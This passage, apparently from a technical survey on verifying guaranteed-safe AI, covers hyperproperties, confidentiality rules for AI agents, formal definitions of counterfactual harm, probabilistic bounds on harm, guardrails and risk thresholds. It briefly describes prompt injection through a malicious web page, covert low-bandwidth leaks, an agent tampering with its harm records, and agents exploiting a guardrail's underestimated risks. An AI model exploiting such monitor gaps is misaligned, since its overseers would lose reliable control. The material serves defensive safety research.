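Robustness is also a hyperproperty. Whether a demand forecast of 900 megawatts is robust depends on what the forecast would have been if one meter reading had been slightly different. Fairness between users requires comparing a run with another in which, say, two households have swapped names but kept their contracts and consumption. ("Fairness" can also mean that every household eventually gets power, which is an ordinary liveness property.) Average response time, taken over all runs, depends on every run, so a nine-second wait is acceptable if enough of the other waits are short.

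Testing runs one at a time cannot show whether a system meets any of these requirements, however many runs the testers examine. For noninterference or robustness, a well-chosen pair of runs can prove a violation, but no finite number of pairs that satisfy the requirement can rule one out. For average response time, no finite number of slow runs can prove a violation, because the average over all runs could still be low.

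Removing some of a system's possible behaviours never breaks an ordinary property, but it can break a hyperproperty. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a program chooses freely whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the set of possible outputs be independent of the secret. If the first two options are removed, the program always outputs the secret and violates the policy. An engineer who adds a filter to a system may therefore have to prove its confidentiality again. Such removals never break the pairwise version of noninterference above, or any other hyperproperty whose violations always show in a finite set of finite runs.

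### Composing a system with itself

A verifier can check some hyperproperties by treating two copies of the system as one larger system. It starts the copies in states that differ only in the secret and runs them side by side. "The two copies' public outputs always agree" is then an ordinary safety property of the larger system, and the verifier can look for an invariant. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this works, with $k$ copies, for every hyperproperty whose violations show in at most $k$ finite runs. The larger system can have many more states, since two copies of a system with a million states have up to a trillion joint states.

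Some hyperproperties cannot be checked with any fixed number of copies. Suppose a system splits a secret into $k$ shares, and an outsider needs all of them to reconstruct it. Checking that the system never gives out all $k$ shares across its runs takes $k$ copies, so no fixed number is enough if $k$ can be any number. Other hyperproperties require some further run to exist. One form of noninterference for nondeterministic systems requires that for any two runs there is a third, with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. No finite set of observations can show that the third run is missing. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, Lamport and Schneider (2021) extended self-composition to a larger class of hyperproperties that includes all the security conditions of this kind they had seen.

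There are also automatic tools, which use HyperLTL, a temporal logic that adds the quantifiers "for every run" and "there is a run". According to *OmegaHyper* (2026), a checker can in principle decide any such formula for a finite-state system, but the computation required grows extremely fast with the number of switches between the two quantifiers. Most published benchmarks have at most one switch. Faster tools that examine runs only up to a fixed length often find violations, but they generally cannot rule them out.

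### Confidential data in AI agents

Noninterference is hard to prove for an AI agent, so designers often enforce a safety property that stands in for it. *Flowsh* (2026), which presents a command shell for agents, describes a common rule. Each piece of data carries a list of the people who may read it, and anything derived from two pieces keeps only the names on both lists. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two. The agent may send data only if every recipient is on that data's list, and a monitor can check this at each step.

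In *Secure Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) prove that a simpler rule holds in an environment where an AI system learns from teachers. The learner needs a teacher's permit to call a tool or export data, and even with a permit it may not move confidential data to a public destination. The proof is short because the environment rechecks the confidentiality labels at each transfer. They then exhaustively checked their implementation within set bounds, covering 6,262 reachable states and more than 72 million transitions, and found no violation.

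They say the rule covers only explicit transfers and doesn't establish noninterference. The agent with the sealed bid would pass if both of its download requests carried a public label. The search of the model also found 21,708 accepted tool calls and exports whose source nobody had confirmed, so a malicious web page could have prompted them. None of the proved rules forbade this, and it took the search to reveal the omission in the specification. Requiring a confirmed source closes the gap.

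*Trident* (2026) proves a true two-run property in the opposite direction, that an attacker's text does not affect what an agent does. Language model output is partly random, so two runs can differ even with identical inputs. The proof therefore compares runs with the same random choices. Under its assumptions, every attacker input leads to the same proposals and tool calls when the design's two budgets for outside influence are set to zero.

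Designers who find noninterference too strict may prefer to allow a small leak. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, explains that this is riskier than it seems because parties who coordinate can use a tiny channel to send the facts that matter most. For example, a burglar needs only one bit to learn whether a company's building is empty tonight.

### The class of each proposed property

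The six kinds of property proposed for guaranteed-safe AI fall into different classes, and some change class with their wording. The examples are invented.

| Property | Example | Class | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the probability of harm | The chance of a blackout in 24 hours is at most 1 in 10,000 | Hyperproperty, because it concerns probabilities over all trajectories | A calculation over the world model |
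| Boundary, as a forbidden action | The agent never writes to storage outside its account | Safety | A monitor that can block the write |
| Boundary, as independence | The agent's outside requests do not depend on a private file | Hyperproperty | Self-composition, for the pairwise version |
| Reversibility | From every reachable state, operators can restore the old settings within an hour | Hyperproperty, because it concerns branching possibilities | Analysis of the possible continuations from each state |
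| Limit on resources or power, as a cap | Charges never exceed 500 pounds | Safety | A monitor that can block the charge |
| Limit on resources or power, against a baseline | The controller leaves its owner with no more control of the grid than doing nothing would | Hyperproperty, because it compares runs | A model of the grid with and without the controller |
| Stopping, without a deadline | The agent eventually stops | Liveness | A proof that some quantity runs out |
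| Stopping, with a deadline | The agent stops within ten seconds of a command | Safety | A monitor, which can enforce it if it controls the power |
| Operating limits | The frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz | Safety | A monitor can detect a breach, but preventing one takes a model of the grid |

Adding a probability to any of the safety or liveness properties in the table can move it out of its class. "The frequency stays in its band" is a condition on each trajectory, and one bad reading refutes it. Adding "with probability at least 99.99%" makes it a condition on the distribution of trajectories, which a single day's readings can neither refute nor confirm. For anything as unpredictable as a power grid, bounding the probability of failure is usually more realistic than proving that nothing will go wrong, and stating such a bound requires a temporal logic that includes probabilities.

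## Writing a bound on the probability of harm

A probability cap states that the probability that this system causes harm $H$ within time $T$ is at most $p$. For the grid controller, $T$ could be 24 hours and $p$ could be 1 in 10,000, and somebody has to justify both numbers. The specification must define "causes" just as carefully, so that outages caused by the controller can be distinguished from those caused by a storm, even though a household that loses power usually can't tell which it was.

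### When an event causes harm

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern work out in full in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). The definition starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables. Some variables have equations that calculate their values from the variables directly influencing them, and factors outside the model, such as the weather, set the values of the rest. To find what would have happened if a variable had been different, the modeller replaces its equation with a fixed value and recalculates the variables that depend on it.

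The definition adds a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility $d$, which is what the affected person could normally expect in the circumstances. Suppose an event $X = x$ happens and the outcome is $o$. The event harms the person if there are an alternative $x'$ and an outcome $o'$ such that:

- $u(o) < d$, so the person ends up below the default.
- $X = x$ rather than $x'$ causes $o$ rather than $o'$, and $u(o) < u(o')$.

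In the simplified version that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the causal claim means that $o'$ would have happened if $X$ had been $x'$.

Suppose a street's utility is 1 with power and 0 without, and the default is 1. The controller orders a battery to discharge at full power, which overloads a cable and cuts power to the street. Discharging at half power would not have overloaded the cable. Both conditions are met, so the order harmed the residents. Now suppose instead that a storm brings down the only line to the street. The residents are again below the default, but they would have lost power whatever the controller had ordered, so the second condition fails and the controller did not harm them.

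The two cases can overlap. Suppose the order burns out the cable at six o'clock, and the storm brings down the line a minute later. By five past six the street would have been dark either way, so the simplified test finds no harm, although most people would say that the controller cut the power. The full definition lets the modeller hold other variables at their actual values. Here, the storm did not cut a live line, because the line was already dead. If the modeller keeps that fact fixed and changes the controller's order, the street has power, so the order counts as harmful. A specification that uses the simplified test would miss any damage the system caused that was about to happen anyway.

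The default utility separates harming people from failing to benefit them. If the controller could have kept the street lit through the storm by lending it a battery reserved for a factory, a better outcome was possible, and whether the controller harmed the residents depends on $d$. The default is 1 if the residents pay for backup power, so the controller harmed them, and 0 if they have no claim on the battery, so it didn't. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing defaults and regard this flexibility as a strength, but somebody has to decide who is entitled to what before a verifier can calculate the probability of harm.

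How a harm is classified also depends on which alternatives the modeller lists. In their main example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him, though doing nothing would have injured him more. They call this harm but not *strict* harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. Bob replies that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the modeller adds "alert Bob" to the alternatives, the same crash is strict harm.

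### Harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA compares the system with a single alternative, in which the AI does nothing. Its example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Let $H_\pi$ mean that a given person comes to harm when the system runs policy $\pi$, and $H_\varnothing$ that the person comes to harm when it does nothing. For one person, the bound is

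$$\Pr(H_\pi \wedge \neg H_\varnothing) \le p,$$

whereas a bound on total harm is $\Pr(H_\pi) \le p$. The first probability can never exceed the second, so a system that meets a total cap also meets a counterfactual cap with the same $p$.

The difference is large where background risk is high. Suppose a region without the controller has blackouts on 100 days in every 100,000, and both caps allow 10.

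| Controller | Days with a blackout | Days with a blackout it caused | Meets the total cap | Meets the counterfactual cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives an order | 100 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Prevents 90 blackouts and causes 1 | 11 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Prevents all 100 and causes 20 | 20 | 20 | No | No |

The total cap rejects the second controller, even though it is worth having. Raising the cap to 20 would admit it, but would also admit the third controller. The counterfactual cap accepts the second and rejects the third, but it also accepts a controller that does nothing while the region loses power. For a system meant to prevent harm, such as an alarm on a hospital ward, a counterfactual cap on its own is nearly worthless. The specification also needs a cap on total harm, even if that cap is looser.

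The bound above covers one person. If $H$ instead means that at least one person loses power, the controller can shift an unavoidable outage from one town to another without raising the probability of $H$. Any comparison of totals also allows such shifts.

### Why outcome statistics are not enough

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much harm an action does. If action $a$ in context $x$ has led to outcome $y$, and $\bar a$ is a default action, the harm is

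$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

In words, it is the expected loss of utility relative to the default action, ignoring cases where the default would have been worse.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The treatments look equally good if we compare only survival rates, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it. Half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which here is $0.3 - 0$ for treatment 1 and $0.4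 - 0.1$ for treatment 2.

This creates a problem for guaranteed-safe AI, because the world model in its formal definition gives only the probabilities of what follows each action. Such a model determines both survival rates, but not how many of the people who die under treatment 2 would have lived without it. To calculate counterfactual harm, the modellers also have to specify which chance events would have been the same under either action. On the grid, for example, the weather would have been the same if the controller had been idle.

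If the modellers can't say this, a verifier can still use an upper bound that needs only the two sets of outcome statistics:

$$\Pr(H_\pi \wedge \neg H_\varnothing) \le \min\{\Pr(H_\pi),\ \Pr(\neg H_\varnothing)\}.$$

For both treatments this gives 0.2, so it can't tell them apart, but it never understates the harm.

In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could cut expected counterfactual harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment's effect. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a bound on counterfactual harm to software that helps experts make predictions. Harm occurs when an expert who would have been right alone gets a prediction wrong with the software. The method looks for settings that keep the expected harm below a limit the user chooses.

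### Disputes over the default

The two groups disagree about what to compare an action with when judging whether it caused harm. Beckers and colleagues object that if the comparison is with a default action, anyone who takes that action can do no harm. For example, if the default is to prescribe the standard medicine, a doctor who prescribes it and sets off a rare allergic reaction would count as having harmed nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not what the doctor ought to do, so the way to learn whether the medicine is harmful is to compare it with no treatment.

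They also have counterexamples. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides against a rescue. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier, so he would have died either way. But if the modeller holds fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The rule that gave the right answer about the storm then implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues handle cases like the storm by choosing which causal paths to count. Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves the modeller too much freedom.

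Measures of the amount of harm also differ. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), also by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, defines it as the lower of the default utility and the alternative outcome's utility, minus the actual outcome's utility. It uses the alternative that makes this difference largest. Treatment 1 then counts as harmful because some of the patients it fails to save would have survived on treatment 2.

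A default action is the more practical choice for a specification. A verifier can run the world model once with the system and once with the default, while the other definition requires a search through alternatives and combinations of fixed variables. Beckers and colleagues concede that this search is intractable in general. They expect most models of harm to be small, but a model of a power grid would be large.

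The default still has to be defined carefully, because "doing nothing" is ambiguous for a system that replaces people. Suppose that before the controller took over, the region's engineers prevented 80 of the 100 blackouts that would otherwise have happened. A controller that never gives an order causes no blackouts compared with idle batteries, but 80 compared with the engineers. Researchers studying side effects have also tried other baselines, such as the state of the world before the system started.

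### The bound in temporal logic

Probabilistic computation tree logic, which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994, adds probabilities to the temporal operators. The total cap on blackouts becomes

$$\mathsf{P}_{\le 0.0001}\,[\,\Diamond_{\le 86400}\ \text{blackout}\,].$$

This holds in a state if the trajectories from that state that include a blackout within 86,400 steps have a combined probability of at most 0.0001. Because the whole expression is a condition on a state, it can appear inside a larger one. For example,

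$$\mathsf{P}_{\ge 1}\,[\,\Box(\text{fault} \rightarrow \mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.999}\,[\,\Diamond_{\le 5}\ \text{line isolated}\,])\,]$$

requires that after every fault, the controller has at least a 99.9% chance of isolating the line within five seconds.

The logic has no operator for what would have happened otherwise, and Dalrymple's thesis proposes an extended specification language that includes counterfactual queries. In a simple case, a verifier can instead use self-composition, which here means modeling two copies of the grid with the same weather and faults but with the controller idle in the second. Let $h$ mean that the street has lost power at some point so far in the first copy, and let $h_\varnothing$ mean the same for the second. The counterfactual cap then limits the probability of $h \wedge \neg h_\varnothing$.

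The writer has to decide when to evaluate this condition. An outage that the controller brought forward by a minute counts if the cap applies at every step, but not if it applies only at the end of the 24 hours, since by then both copies have lost power. Choosing between these two formulas raises the same dispute as the burnt-out cable and the storm.

### The worst case over a set of models

All of this assumes the model gives definite probabilities. With Knightian uncertainty, it gives a set of probabilities, and the bound has to hold for all of them. Suppose the chance of a blackout is 0.00002 if a factory leaves its furnace off tonight and 0.00015 if the furnace runs. If the modellers knew the furnace runs one night in ten, the overall chance would be about 0.00003, below the cap of 0.0001. If they can't justify any figure for how likely the furnace is to run, the bound is 0.00015, which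 exceeds the cap, so the controller fails.

Over many steps, a verifier can calculate the worst case backwards from the deadline. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability of a blackout within $k$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already a blackout, and $V_0(s)$ is 0 for every other state. For a controller whose order $\pi(s)$ depends only on the current state,

$$V_k(s) = \sup_{q \,\in\, m(s,\pi(s))}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,V_{k-1}(s'),$$

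where $q$ ranges over the distributions that the model allows for the next state. The calculation treats the unknowns as an opponent who chooses afresh at every step, which can be much more pessimistic than a single fixed but unknown probability.

For a counterfactual cap, the unknowns must take the same values in the real run and in the comparison. Otherwise the verifier might compare a night when the furnace runs with one when it doesn't, and attribute the difference to the controller. The thesis includes this requirement, since its test is whether the person would have been unharmed under the same "resolution of unknowns".

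### Supermartingale certificates

The backward calculation has to visit every state, which is impossible for a real grid. A supermartingale certificate avoids this with a function $B$ that gives each state a danger score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in every harmful state, and from any other state its expected value at the next step is no higher than its current value. The probability of *ever* reaching a harmful state is then at most $B(s_0)$, the score of the starting state.

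To see why, imagine a share whose price follows $B$, so that nobody can expect to profit by holding it. If it costs 0.0001 today, the chance that it ever reaches 1 can't exceed 1 in 10,000. Otherwise an investor could buy it now, sell if it reached 1, and make money on average.

For a toy example, suppose the grid has a safety margin that takes whole values, with a blackout at 0. Each second the margin rises by one with probability 0.9 and falls by one with probability 0.1. The score $B(k) = (1/9)^k$ works, because its expected value at the next step is

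$$0.9\left(\tfrac19\right)^{k+1} + 0.1\left(\tfrac19\right)^{k-1} = \left(\tfrac19\right)^k.$$

From a margin of 5, the chance of a blackout is at most $(1/9)^5$, or about 0.000017, however long the controller runs.

Real margins have a ceiling. If this one stops at 10, the score can be expected to rise slightly from there, since the margin can only stay put or fall. A time limit allows for this. If the expected rise is never more than $c$ per step, then

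$$\Pr(\text{harm within } T \text{ steps}) \le B(s_0) + cT.$$

Here $c$ is about $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$, which adds 0.00002 over 86,400 steps. The bound is then about 0.00004, still under the cap. With Knightian uncertainty, the condition on the expected score must hold for every distribution in the set.

Nobody could write down $B$ by hand for a realistic grid with a neural controller. Ammann proposes training a neural network to serve as the certificate, since testing a certificate with a trusted checker takes much less computation than finding one. Untrusted AI can do the search, because a bad certificate fails the check.

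### Learning a cautious bound from data

A worst case over *every* conceivable theory of the world would be useless, since some theory predicts disaster from any action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use data to decide which theories to consider. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' predictions can be badly wrong if the correct member is in the minority. Using the most worried member's prediction is always safe, but it lets the least credible member veto any action. As a compromise, they use the highest prediction of harm among the members whose theories are still plausible given the data.

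Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as data arrive. Harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't, so any of the definitions above could be used. Developers don't have to write the definition down, but they need a source of data that carries information about harm, and the paper leaves that to future work. Before each action, a guardrail estimates a bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is above a threshold.

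The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that there are at most countably many theories, all distinct, and that the true one has a prior above zero. The posterior then concentrates on the true theory. After some finite number of observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm always predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does. The result doesn't give that number, so nobody can tell when the guarantee begins.

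The second result drops the assumption of independence, which is unrealistic for a system whose own actions affect what it observes. If $W$ is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory, then $W$ is a supermartingale, meaning that it never rises in expectation. By the same reasoning as for the share price, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. The guardrail can therefore ignore very implausible theories with little risk of discarding the true one. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest prediction among the theories kept is a valid bound at every step.

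Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and predict harm from an action with probabilities 0.001, 0.02 and 0.6. The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.009. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and the bound is 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.005$, it keeps all three and the bound rises to 0.6.

The method is demanding when applied to the grid controller. The chance of harm over the whole deployment is at most $\delta$ plus the sum of the thresholds for individual actions. To keep that chance within 1 in 10,000 over 86,400 steps, the thresholds must average less than about 1 in 900 million. With a thousand equally likely theories, $\alpha$ must be below 1 in 10 million, so the guardrail's decisions will depend on some very unlikely theories. In practice, nobody knows the prior of the true theory, so nobody can be sure that $\alpha$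 is small enough.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the records of harm. While the records are accurate, the theories "harm is recorded" and "harm has occurred" fit the data equally well, however much is collected. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail very probably keeps both. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could therefore block the first attempt.

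### The exploding bandit

They tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown rewards. There were 10 arms, each with 10 visible yes-or-no features. An arm's average reward depended on which features a hidden list marked as valuable. The 1,024 possible lists were all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the agent's goal conflicted directly with its safety. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 of them for each setting.

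One guardrail used the true probability of harm, which wouldn't be available in practice. It allowed almost no explosions at low thresholds, but they were common at a threshold of 0.1. This isn't surprising, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk together have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Another guardrail used the average prediction of all the theories. It also prevented explosions at low thresholds and allowed many at higher ones, but the agent generally earned less reward than with the first guardrail.

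When $\alpha$ was near 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. When $\alpha$ was near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the simple average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The guardrail from the first result was about as conservative as the cautious guardrail with a low $\alpha$, although the experiment violated that result's assumptions.

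Another test measured how often the cautious bound was at least as high as the true risk. For larger $\alpha$ this happened much more often than the theory guarantees, but only because of less dangerous actions, where caution matters less. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. The experiment supports the theorem, which only covers small $\alpha$, but it gives little reason to prefer the cautious guardrail to a plain average at the settings where an agent can still do useful work.

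Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. One is overcaution, since a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help. Two more are computational: estimating the posteriors, and finding the cautious theory quickly enough to check each action. They suggest training neural networks for both. A full theory of the world may also be too large to handle, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. A fifth problem is turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something that can be given a probability, while keeping track of the description's ambiguity.

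The last problem, probably the most serious for a capable agent, is error in the learned estimates. The theorems apply to exact posteriors, but a neural network only approximates them. An agent that proposes many actions may find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

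## Choosing the probability threshold and the time horizon

Every method for bounding the probability of harm compares the bound with a threshold that somebody has to choose. The grid controller's cap is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout in 24 hours. A controller that ran every day at exactly that risk would black out its region about once every 27 years. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the blackout would be, how many such controllers there are, and how reliable the estimate is.

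### Converting between seconds, years and fleets

Suppose the chance of a blackout in any one step is $p$, as long as none has happened yet. The chance of a blackout within $n$ steps is then

$$1-(1-p)^n \le np,$$

and the two sides are nearly equal when $np$ is small. For $N$ independent copies of the controller, $nN$ replaces $n$.

| Chance of a blackout | One controller, one day | One controller, one year | 1,000 independent controllers, one year |
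|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion per second | 0.0086% | 3.1% | Almost certain (more than 31 expected) |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 0.0000024% | 0.0009% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 per day | 0.01% | 3.6% | Almost certain (more than 36 expected) |

A probability of one in a billion therefore means very little without a unit of time. One in a billion per second only just meets the grid controller's cap, and one in a billion per hour is 3,600 times stricter than that.

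The unit should also suit the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a failure rate suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous, while an emergency shutdown system needs a limit on the chance that it fails when called upon. For flight controls, they suggest a limit per flight instead of per hour, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. Similarly, if most of the grid controller's risk falls in the evening peak, an hourly average would make a two-hour deployment at six o'clock look much safer than it is.

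### The numbers other industries use

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies each way an airliner's systems can fail by how bad the result would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits, which are averages and apply "on the order of" the stated figure:

| Class of failure | Typical effect on people on board | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
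| Minor | Some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 in a million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that catastrophic system failures should together occur less than once in 10 million flight hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways and allowed each a hundredth of the total.

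The limit of one in a billion therefore applies to one type of failure, and it depends on a round-number guess about how many types there are. The FAA adds that its figures are not targets for accident rates. It also forbids designs in which any single failure leads to catastrophe, almost regardless of how improbable that failure is, and generally considers a calculation alone insufficient. An AI specification that copied the number without these rules would leave out much of what has made the number work.

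IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics, sorts safety functions into four "safety integrity levels". For a function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 requires fewer than 1 per 100 million hours. In the British nuclear industry, the limits apply to people's risk of death instead of equipment failures. The risk to a member of the public may not exceed 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

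Those two limits come from a wider British scheme. In 1986 the report of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk and base them on public opinion. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes the scheme as it applies across industries. An individual's annual risk of death is unacceptable above about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million for both. Real risks are usually far below the upper limits. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work.

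Between the two limits, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. For an AI system, the people who build and license it should have that duty, because the system itself should gain nothing by going beyond its specification.

### Why worse accidents have to be rarer

A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish one large accident from many small ones. If each person in a region of a million people has a 1 in a million chance per year of dying because of the controller, this could mean one death in a typical year, or the death of everyone in the region once in a million years. Most people would consider the second much worse.

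Regulators therefore also use F–N curves, which plot the yearly frequency $F$ of accidents that kill $N$ or more people. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. It based this limit on Canvey Island, an industrial complex on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there to be just tolerable after improvements.

The criterion gives a rough check on the grid controller. At its cap, the controller would black out the region with a probability of about 3.6% per year. To stay within 1 in 5,000 for accidents with 50 deaths, fewer than about 1 in 180 of those blackouts could kill that many people. This might hold for a short outage in summer but not for a long one in a freezing winter, so the specification probably needs a separate, stricter cap for long blackouts. (HSE intended the criterion only for major industrial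 sites, and doubts that it suits even burst dams.)

There is more than one way to extend the limit to larger accidents. One is to keep $F \times N$ constant:

$$F = \frac{0.01}{N}.$$

This allows 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years. Each tenfold range of severity, such as 100 to 1,000 deaths, then contributes the same expected number of deaths per year. A society that particularly dreads large disasters could keep $F \times N^2$ constant instead, which allows 1,000 deaths only once in 2 million years. One reason to be this averse is that a large enough disaster overwhelms the hospitals and emergency services that limit the damage from smaller ones. Another is that it may leave nobody able to apply its lessons.

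Actual limits vary even more than these two lines. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues, which found that the acceptable frequency of accidents with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. A specification writer copying a limit from another industry could therefore choose values that differ by a factor of 100,000.

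Dalrymple and colleagues mention that society could impose curves of this kind on AI developers. If we extend the more lenient line to the death of everyone on Earth, it allows about 1 chance in 800 billion per year. Nobody designed these curves for extinction, and no available evidence could show that an AI system meets such a limit. But the calculation suggests that thresholds taken from ordinary industry, such as 1 in a million per year, would be very lax for that outcome.

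### Copies that fail together

In the table above, 1,000 independent controllers have a 0.9% chance of causing at least one blackout per year if each has a 1 in a billion chance per hour. Real controllers run the same software, so they may share a flaw. In the extreme case, a particular date or weather pattern makes all of them fail at once. The chance of any blackout is then only 0.0009% per year, but all 1,000 regions lose power together.

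The expected number of blackouts is the same whether the copies fail independently or share a flaw, and adding the copies' probabilities still gives a valid upper limit on the chance of at least one. But a shared flaw makes a very large accident more likely. If the copies are independent, two or more will fail in the same hour only about once in 230 million years. If they share a flaw, all 1,000 could fail together about once in 114,000 years. A specification for a fleet therefore needs a cap on simultaneous failures, which a cap on each copy doesn't provide.

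Shared flaws are even more damaging where engineers multiply probabilities, as they do for redundant parts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two components that each fail with probability $1/n$ fail together with probability $1/n^2$ if their failures are independent, and give several models that screen for malicious inputs as a possible use. The difficulty lies in showing independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider three separately written programs that vote on each output, once a second. If each fails on 1 in a million executions, independently, a majority fails with probability

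$$3 \times (10^{-6})^2 \times 3600 \approx 10^{-8}$$

per hour. Without independence, the figure could be anything from 0 to about 1 in 100.

Separate teams do not guarantee independence either. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because people tend to find the same problems difficult. AI models trained on similar data may well have the same weakness. The FAA expects manufacturers to check claims of independence by looking for shared causes of failure, including design and maintenance errors, fires, lightning and bird strikes. A similar list for AI controllers would include the training data, the weather forecast they all use, and the world model used in their proofs.

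### How long a guarantee lasts

Most bounds loosen as the horizon grows, simply because there are more steps in which something can go wrong. Errors in the world model add to this. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step. A policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps will then meet it in the real world with probability at least

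$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1 in a million, this is about 99.6% after an hour, 92% after a day (the grid controller's 86,400 steps), and practically zero after a year. The missing 8% after a day is already more than 800 times the cap of 1 in 10,000. Keeping this allowance for model error within the cap would require an $\epsilon$ below about 1 in 860 million, and a value near that limit would leave no room for the risk that the model does include.

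The formula overestimates the risk because it counts every error in the model as a failure, though most errors wouldn't cause a blackout. If only 1 in 1,000 did, the 8% would shrink to 0.008%, just within the cap, but someone would have to justify that ratio.

The formula also treats errors as random events that arrive over time, but some errors are there from the start. If there is a 5% chance that the modellers left out a type of relay fault, the proof has a 5% chance of not applying to the real grid, however short the deployment. Running the verifier again on the same model won't reveal the omission. A short horizon helps most when a model goes out of date, for example because people change their behaviour or engineers install new equipment.

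Dalrymple and colleagues advise verifying the system again before each new deployment, but the risk still accumulates. If the controller passes every morning at exactly 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk is 3.6%. Repeating the verification allows the verifier to use new data and refuse a deployment. In the earlier toy model of a grid's safety margin, a controller that starts the day with a margin of 5 has a risk of about 0.00004. If the margin has fallen to 3 by the next morning, the bound rises to about 0.0014, which exceeds 1 in 10,000, and the verifier should keep the controller off the grid.

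The cap must also apply to a fixed period, not to each deployment. Otherwise an operator could make verification easier by splitting the day into 24 one-hour deployments, each allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000. Every deployment would pass, but the risk for the day could be 24 times as high as intended. Adding a yearly cap for the whole programme to the daily one prevents this.

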